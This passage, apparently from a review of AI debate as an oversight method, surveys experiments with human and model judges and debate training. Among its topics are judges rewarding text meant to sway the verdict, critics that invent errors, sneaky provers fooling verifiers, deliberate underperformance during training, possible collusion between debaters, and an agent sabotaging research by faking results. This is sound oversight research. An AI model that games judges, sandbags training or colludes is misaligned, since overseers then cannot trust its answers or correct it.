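The voting results come from a reanalysis of the same participants' answers. The researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into artificial groups of three and counted their votes, once equally and once weighted by confidence. The weighted vote's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final score in the human experiments. But weighting by confidence produced only two more right verdicts among the 72 groups than a simple majority did. If three people are each right 58.6% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 63% of the time, almost exactly the simple vote's accuracy. The benefit therefore seems to come from combining several people's judgments, which an overseer can do by paying three people to read each debate.

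Talking with other people or with models did not measurably improve people's accuracy. Groups of two to four people discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Accuracy among people who talked with two models that argued opposite sides went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was also not a significant change.

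The study's finding about judges in the minority comes from panels of language models, not people. The researchers gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 opposing general beliefs, had them judge a debate separately, and then had them discuss it. In panels of three, minority judges gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong answer 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the rates were 16.5% and 8.6%. The pattern reversed when panels mixed different models with different personas. In mixed panels of seven, minority judges gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time.

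The study suggests that wrong positions may be more persuasive when the judges are alike. But the difference within panels of identical models was not significant, and the copies with the wrong belief may just have followed their instructions more closely. The clearer result is that models switched to the majority's position. This reduced accuracy when panels had to reach a consensus. In panels where most judges held the right general belief, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% during the discussion, partly because the researchers counted a failure to agree as a wrong answer.

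### Why the model judges gained less

Models judging alone were much more accurate on these topics than people were at the start. Without an assigned belief, the five proprietary models were right 85% to 93% of the time before the debate, which left few errors to correct. Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell 6 points after debate and 8 after consultancy, so having a second debater argue the other side made little difference.

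Three small open models became less accurate after debate, and the order of the arguments explains much of the drop. Llama-3.1-8B was right 74.4% of the time before the debate. Afterwards, its accuracy was 83.3% when the argument for the right answer came first, but only 42.4% when it came second. Gemma-3-4B scored 67.7% and 27.3% in the same two cases. An overseer who always showed the arguments in one order could mistake this bias for a large benefit or harm from debate.

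The researchers also told models to start from a right or wrong general belief, to imitate the human participants. Debate then moved Claude Sonnet 4 slightly further towards whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the right belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the wrong one. But debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% when it started with the wrong belief. These results are difficult to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the arguments were good enough. A model that ignored a good argument may only have been following the first instruction.

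### When judges already know the model's answer

The judges in all these debates had no reason to favour one side on the grounds that an AI system had proposed it. In practice, a person overseeing a model will often see its answer first and know that the model is usually right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this. Their main study shows how a judge might behave before a debate begins, although it did not include a debate.

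The 106 participants, freelancers in the United Kingdom, each worked through 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the participant went through four steps:

1. They estimated the probability that each answer was right.
2. They read an answer with an explanation from GPT-4, knowing that such answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time".
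3. They revised their estimate.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate.

Half of the participants also received questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 74% for the others. Both groups did about as well as they would have by accepting every GPT-4 answer without checking it, since those answers were right 75% of the time.

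GPT-4's answer changed how participants used the evidence they found. They became more confident in the answer when they read it, and more confident still during their research. This happened even on the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, although their confidence rose less on those. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports an existing belief, in this case that the model was probably right. The study doesn't isolate the effect of the opinions that participants held before they saw GPT-4's answer.

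Bias may not be the whole explanation. Someone who searches for a mistake and finds none has some reason to become more confident, and these mistakes were hard to find. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. No group did the research without seeing the model's answer first, so the study can't show how much was due to bias and how much to the difficulty of the search.

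A debate could help with this problem, because the opponent is supposed to produce the contradicting evidence that a lone reader fails to find. The team's preliminary experiment offers only weak support. In it, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about similar problems, and half also read the model's arguments for both answers. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone. As in the work of Parrish and colleagues, neither side replied to the other.

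Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could question a chatbot beat both the chatbot and unaided people on exam questions. Conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 human turns, compared with 5.6 for a wrong one, probably partly because harder questions led to longer conversations. People who didn't question the chatbot at all did best. They may have given their own answer when they knew it and trusted the chatbot when they didn't. This strategy raises accuracy without catching the model's mistakes, and once the model knows more than the person on every question, it means always deferring to the model.

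These results suggest that designers should, where possible, hide which answer the model gave, or at least record the judge's opinion before revealing the model's answer. They should also compare debate with accepting the model's answer. The human experiments with assigned sides leave this comparison out because the adviser is wrong half the time, which makes accepting the adviser's answer useless. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a leading model.

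A judge may be useful for filtering a model's answers even if accepting every answer would lead to fewer mistakes. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a judge who rules correctly in 84% of debates decides which of its answers to accept. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts about 76 right ones and 2 wrong ones, so 98% of the accepted answers are right. A judge who rules correctly in only 57.6% of debates accepts about 52 right answers and 4 wrong ones. That judge rejects 38 right answers, and only 92% of the accepted answers are right. The 98% and 92% figures assume that the model's real mistakes are no harder to judge than the falsehoods in the experiments.

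### Experts, long technical work and trained debaters

None of the judges in these experiments were experts in the subject. An expert can check more of what a debater says, but may also hold a firmer opinion. The COVID-19 study tested people with firm opinions and no special training, so its results are weak evidence of how a surgeon would judge a debate about surgery.

The disputes were also short. Sessions in the 2023 experiment averaged about 1,000 words, and the debaters needed to reveal only 3.5% of a story to settle a question about it. A flaw in a large program or a research plan may depend on many details, none decisive alone. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* raises the related problem that a debater may have knowledge from long experience, such as an expert's intuition, but be unable to justify it in a few quotations.

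The AI debaters all worked from written instructions and were not trained to win in front of these judges, so they may have missed the best dishonest strategies. The human debaters may have missed them too, even though they competed on a leaderboard. Models already trained to be helpful and honest are especially unlikely to find these strategies. The 2023 study therefore warns against using only such models as debaters, because a successful way of lying might then first appear in a more capable system, before honest debaters had learned to answer it.

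## Training models by having them win debates

Most of the debaters described so far worked from written instructions. The original proposal was meant for training models, which can bring out honest or dishonest strategies that instructions alone would not.

### The training loop

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues published a detailed test of such training. A single model plays two roles, Alice and Bob, with different instructions for each. Alice receives a problem and writes a solution, then Bob reads the solution and writes a critique. A weaker judge, whose weights never change, then votes on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is r, the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r.

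The program also has to work out which turn was responsible for a verdict. It picks a turn at random and runs the debate once up to that point. The model then writes several alternatives for that turn, and the program plays each one out to a verdict. For example, if the turn is Bob's, Alice might get two of the eight votes after one critique and six after another. Bob's reward is then 0.75 for the first critique and 0.25 for the second. Alice's solution was the same both times, so the difference must come from the critiques or from chance in the voting. Training makes the first critique more likely. About half of each batch trains Alice and half trains Bob, and both halves update the same weights.

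After training, the developer keeps only Alice's first response, so the generator's accuracy is the main outcome. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. They would accept a Bob who lies, as long as Alice's solutions are correct.

The judge still matters because its verdicts determine what Alice learns, but its accuracy can be a misleading measure of how well it trains her. Suppose 70 of Alice's 100 answers are right, and she gets a reward of 1 for each answer the judge accepts. A lenient judge accepts 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, so about 70% of its verdicts are correct. A harsh judge accepts 40% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, so only 55% of its verdicts are correct. But the harsh judge gives Alice a much stronger incentive to be right, because a right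 answer earns her 0.30 more on average than a wrong one, compared with only 0.05 more from the lenient judge.

### Two earlier experiments

In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues trained a small Llama 3 model to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts. For each turn, they sampled two speeches from the debater, continued the debate from each one to the end, and trained the debater to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. Training raised the model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

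The debaters' replies to each other seem to have contributed little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 68% of the time with a single consultant and 77% with debate. Averaging the judge's verdicts on two separate consultants, one for each answer, gave 72%, and showing the judge both consultants' speeches together gave 75%. Most of debate's advantage therefore came from the judge hearing a case for each answer. The judge also did just as well after one-round debates, in which nobody could reply.

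Training with an opponent did change how the models argued. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while the trained consultants quoted fewer and repeated themselves more. The debaters' strategies also carried over better to a judge they had not trained against. But the program assigned the answers the models argued for, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate training makes a model choose right answers more often.

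Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to give right answers, but they used answer keys. At OpenAI, using models from the GPT-4 family, they had one model, the "prover", solve grade-school maths problems in either a helpful or a sneaky role. They rewarded the helpful prover for right solutions that convinced a small verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that convinced it. In each round, they trained a new verifier on a mixture that included solutions from earlier provers, then trained the prover against it.

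Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and the helpful prover became more accurate. People who had 45 seconds to check a solution also got better at judging the helpful prover's work. A prover trained only for correct answers was more accurate, but its solutions became hard for people to follow. The team calls the accuracy given up for readable solutions a "legibility tax".

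The verifier's size mattered too. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable when it had only a ten-thousandth. A verifier with as much computing power as the prover didn't become harder to fool, perhaps because a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

### Training with and without a critic

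Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic could protect a judge that never sees the answers and never improves. The debaters started as a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge could solve about 66% of them on its own, while the debating model started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

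The table gives the highest accuracy that Alice reached on problems held back from training:

| What determined Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge, reading only her solution (RLAIF) | 72.6% |
| The judge, reading her solution and Bob's critique (debate) | 74.7% |
| The known answer (RLVR) | 77.3% |

Known answers were worth 4.7 percentage points more than the judge alone, and debate recovered 2.1 of them:

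(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

The 45% is rough because the team ran RLVR only once. If RLVR's true peak were one point lower, debate would have recovered 57% of the gap, and if it were one point higher, 37%. Debate's lead over RLAIF is based on four debate runs and three RLAIF runs. The team calculated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but acknowledges this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

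The results after the peak matter more, because a developer without known answers can't see when accuracy peaks. A method that stays near its best is therefore much more useful than one that has to be stopped at the right moment. With RLAIF, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, and the judge's MCC, which measures how closely its verdicts follow the truth, declined steadily. With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak. Debate took longer to reach that level, partly because the team had to use a quarter of the learning rate to keep training stable.

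Without a critic, Alice learned to add text meant to influence the verdict that did nothing to solve the problem. By 30% of the way through training, one such addition appeared in about 90% of her solutions. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob as the critic, Alice did not develop the same tricks, though she still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem faulty.

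*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) provides independent evidence of what happens when models train without an opponent. Training Qwen3 models against a model judge raised the share of answers the judge passed from 72% to 94%, while accuracy on grade-school problems stayed at 20%. The gap between the two reached 74 points, out of a possible 80 at that accuracy. Zhou had suppressed the models' reasoning, which kept their accuracy low and left room for the large gap. Judges from other developers also accepted wrong answers. A strict panel of judges from three model families still passed 55% of them, so adding more judges would not have solved the problem.

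Kenton and colleagues tried other remedies that did not need a critic. Having the judge compare two solutions sped up reward hacking, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons unrelated to correctness. When Alice had to write in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell more steeply.

In preliminary tests, a critic that didn't train alongside Alice was no better than no critic at all. This suggests that Bob has to keep adapting as Alice does. An optimised critic added little in the best-of-N experiments described earlier, which is evidence against this, but those experiments involved no training.

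Learning to convince the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. With RLVR, rewards were much higher on the training problems than on new ones, but with a model judge the difference was small. This contrast grew when the team used only a fifth of the training problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could affect how a model behaves on all the others.

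### A weaker judge, and debaters told to mislead

The team switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its responses to fewer than 50 words to make it more dependent on the debate. This judge became unreliable fastest when it saw only Alice's solution, more slowly when it also saw Bob's critique, and most slowly when Alice could reply to the critique. Alice's accuracy was lowest in the first setup and highest in the last. When she could reply, training with the weakened judge brought her to almost the same accuracy as training with the standard judge without a reply.

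The rebuttal did not help the standard judge, whose verdicts the critique alone had kept reliable. Elasky and colleagues had found that rebuttals rarely changed a verdict, but their debaters were not being trained. These results suggest that a rebuttal can become useful once training rewards the critic for misleading the judge. In front of the weakened judge, Bob often made up errors in Alice's work, and her replies became emphatic and accusatory. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it had read both arguments.

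In another test, the team told Alice to give a wrong final answer. Her accuracy started much lower than in the ordinary runs, but training raised it to about the same peak. When the team also told Bob to mislead the weakened judge, Alice still reached roughly the usual peak, although the judge's verdicts were less reliable. The team's explanation is that solving the problem was an easier way to win than following the instruction.

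Debate wasn't needed for this recovery, which also happened without a critic, but it again kept the judge reliable and Alice's accuracy high afterwards. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, since a model may stop following an instruction in its prompt more easily than it would drop a goal learned in earlier training.

The reward overrode good instructions as well as bad ones. In most runs, the team told Bob to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded anything. A Bob told only to make the strongest case against Alice ended up behaving the same way.

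### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs, Bob's critiques had no length limit. They became much longer, the judge favoured the longer text, and Bob won on almost every problem. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. If the judge votes against every solution, Alice gets no more reward for a right answer than for a wrong one, so she has nothing to learn from.

The team solved this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and reducing the reward in proportion to any excess. The limit did not apply to Bob's private reasoning. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, but Alice's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues think that a debater will hack the judge unless the rules restrict the players.

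A word limit protects the judge from a persuasive critic, but it also restricts honest criticism. A critic can easily explain an arithmetic slip in 100 words, but may not have room to explain a subtle flaw in a long program or research plan, so the judge could miss the flaw.

Bob seems able to recognise mistakes, even though he failed to become a better critic. In a separate experiment, the team kept Alice fixed and trained Bob using known answers, and he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. He improved only slowly when he was rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. A critic's skill is of limited use if the judge can't recognise good criticism, and here the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have been too reluctant to change its verdict.

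### A similar experiment in which the judge got worse

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained one model as both generator and critic on competition mathematics. Wells and colleagues used copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, as debaters and Llama 3.1 8B as the weaker of two judges. With this judge, the generator's accuracy rose further with a critic than without one, though not as far as with known answers. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions during training, because the critic had learned to call nearly every solution wrong. When the judge was a copy of the debating model, this happened more slowly, and the critic gave no clear advantage in accuracy. These results come from one run of each method.

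The generator can improve while the judge gets worse, as the harsh judge above illustrates. Even if the judge rejects most right solutions, it may still be more likely to accept a right solution than a wrong one. This can't continue indefinitely, because a judge that rejects everything doesn't reward right answers over wrong ones.

The two teams disagree about why their results differ. Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their debate, in which the critic was rewarded only for getting the solution rejected, had no incentive to be honest, and always spoke last. Kenton and colleagues think the problems Wells and colleagues used were too easy. The Qwen model could already solve and judge most of them, so Wells and colleagues had to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues' own debaters had harder problems and still had to learn both to solve them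 and to criticise solutions.

Neither explanation is enough on its own. In the main version of the debate that Kenton and colleagues ran, Bob also spoke last and gained only when Alice lost, yet the judge stayed reliable for a long time. Their judge failed too when critiques had no word limit, though the problems were hard. Word limits and the strength of the judge may matter as much as the difficulty of the problems, but neither team varied all these factors separately.

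Wells and colleagues suggest penalising critiques that the generator can show to be baseless, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. Allowing a rebuttal helped with the weakened judge, which gives some support to the idea that the critic shouldn't have the last word. However, the penalty would require someone to decide which critiques are baseless, and a judge that accepts them would be a poor choice.

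### Models that hold back during training

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries, so if a model never gives its best answer on some subject, training cannot reinforce that answer. Exploration hacking is when a model deliberately withholds its best answers to influence the outcome of training. In September 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues reported two experiments on whether debate training removes such underperformance, which they created artificially in small models.

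In the first experiment, the team trained only the critic. They had already trained it to accept another model's false answers to health questions, even though it could answer the questions correctly itself. Now, each time it accepted a false answer, an artificial judge penalised it with probability c. The average reward was 1 − c for accepting a false answer and 1 for rejecting it, so with c = 0.1 the difference was only 0.1.

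Critics trained with weaker judges lagged further behind a critic that had never learned to defer. Even with a perfect judge, training corrected this behaviour slowly. After more than 6,000 training steps, the critic detected about 74% of false health answers, up from 8%, and the rate was still rising. The comparison critic had levelled off near 90% much earlier. Critics trained with real model judges recovered slightly less than the results with artificial judges would predict. The experiment can't separate the effect of a smaller penalty from that of a more random one.

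In the second experiment, both debaters were copies of a model that the team had first trained to answer every question wrongly. During debate training, the team instructed them to keep giving wrong answers to health questions, which made up about 14% of the total. Accuracy recovered well on the other subjects but much more slowly on health, and even more slowly there when the debates had more rounds.

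Improvement on other subjects had stopped carrying over to health, an effect that Brown and colleagues call generalisation splitting. Training only on other subjects barely improved the health answers when the instruction was in place, but restored them almost completely when it was absent. The debaters had not outwitted the judges, who tended to penalise their attempts to underperform. The debaters also agreed with each other less often on health questions than on the rest, which is evidence against collusion.

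When health questions made up half of the training set, both groups recovered at the same rate. The slow recovery therefore came mostly from too little practice on health questions. This also helps explain why Kenton and colleagues saw a quick recovery. They told Alice to answer wrongly on every problem, so every debate was an opportunity to correct her. But a developer facing real exploration hacking wouldn't know which subjects needed more practice.

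### From winning debates to a safety argument

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training. A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system can be trusted in one particular use. In this one, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman agent for its own AI research. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an isolated datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre.

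The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game almost as well as possible.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share, ε′, of cases.
3. While the model is in use, continued training keeps its error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. Errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues don't think current techniques can support a strong version of this argument. The training experiments test parts of the first two claims and provide indirect evidence about the third.

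**Convergence and exploration.** The first claim requires training to settle at a point where neither debater could do noticeably better by changing strategy. Kenton and colleagues looked for signs of this by matching each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and vice versa. Bob showed no clear improvement after about the first quarter of training, and Alice showed none after about 40%. They saw no clear sign of the debaters cycling through strategies, which Irving and colleagues had considered possible.

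This shows that training had stopped finding better strategies, but not that none existed. Buhl and colleagues also require an exploration guarantee, evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards by avoiding certain strategies. One of their proposed tests keeps Alice fixed and trains Bob harder against her. If her reward barely falls, she probably wasn't relying on him to hold back. They also suggest looking inside the model for signs of untried strategies, but they don't yet know how to obtain a robust guarantee. Experiments by Brown and colleagues show why one is needed, since deliberately weak performance survived thousands of training steps with a weak judge.

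Kenton and colleagues add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both debaters try to win. Models that already share a hidden goal could cooperate to fool the judge. The researchers hope to avoid this by starting debate training before a model is misaligned enough to collude. The developer would then have to show that training began early enough.

**Honest play and good judgment.** For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues imagine a process, impractical to run, in which people judge every possible line of argument and counterargument. Debate has to give nearly the same answers as this process, and the process has to be right nearly all the time. They had in mind prover-estimator debate, which includes a defence against obfuscated arguments. Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Wells and colleagues used it, and the small models that Guan and Hou trained on it barely learned to play it.

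The process also depends on good human judgment, which a model would imitate during training. Random mistakes should average out, but a debater can learn to exploit systematic ones, such as the judges' preference for long or forceful critiques. That preference appeared with different models in two separate projects, so it is probably not peculiar to one judge.

Buhl and colleagues also differ from Kenton and colleagues on who has to be honest. Buhl and colleagues want a game in which honesty is the best strategy for both debaters, while Kenton and colleagues require only that Alice's first answer be right. Alice and Bob share weights, so Kenton and colleagues' training rewards the same model for correct solutions as Alice and sometimes for misleading critiques as Bob. Kenton and colleagues think debate's main benefit is preventing the wider misalignment that can develop when training rewards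 bad behaviour by mistake. Rewarding Bob for baseless criticism could be such a mistake. Their experiments measured only performance on mathematics and the judge's reliability, so they can't show whether Bob's misleading behaviour spreads outside debates.

**Continued training.** A model might behave differently once it meets new situations, or might only have pretended to be honest during training. Under the third claim, the company therefore keeps putting every answer and action through debate and retrains the model every k steps. If a single decision can do at most ρ of damage and the model makes T decisions, the loss compared with a perfectly aligned system grows no faster than

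ρk√T + ρε′T.

The first term accounts for the delay before each correction, and the second accounts for errors that debate fails to catch. When the number of decisions rises from 10,000 to a million, the first term grows tenfold and the second a hundredfold. In the long run, debate quality therefore matters more than retraining speed.

None of the experiments continued training while a model was in use. But the fall in accuracy with RLAIF shows how continued training could make a system worse, because each update would teach it more ways to satisfy the judge. The plateau with debate is more encouraging, but the experiment covered only one kind of problem and didn't test whether the plateau would last with further training.

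**Low stakes.** The fourth claim depends more on the agent's surroundings than on debate. Buhl and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that every remaining error is a deliberate step towards sabotage. An agent that takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 1% would take about ten harmful ones, so the argument works only if sabotage requires many more than ten. Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop harmful actions from accumulating between runs, and the company uses a paper only if it passes several separate debates. The safety case does not cover uses in which a single action could cause a disaster, because none of these measures would protect against it.
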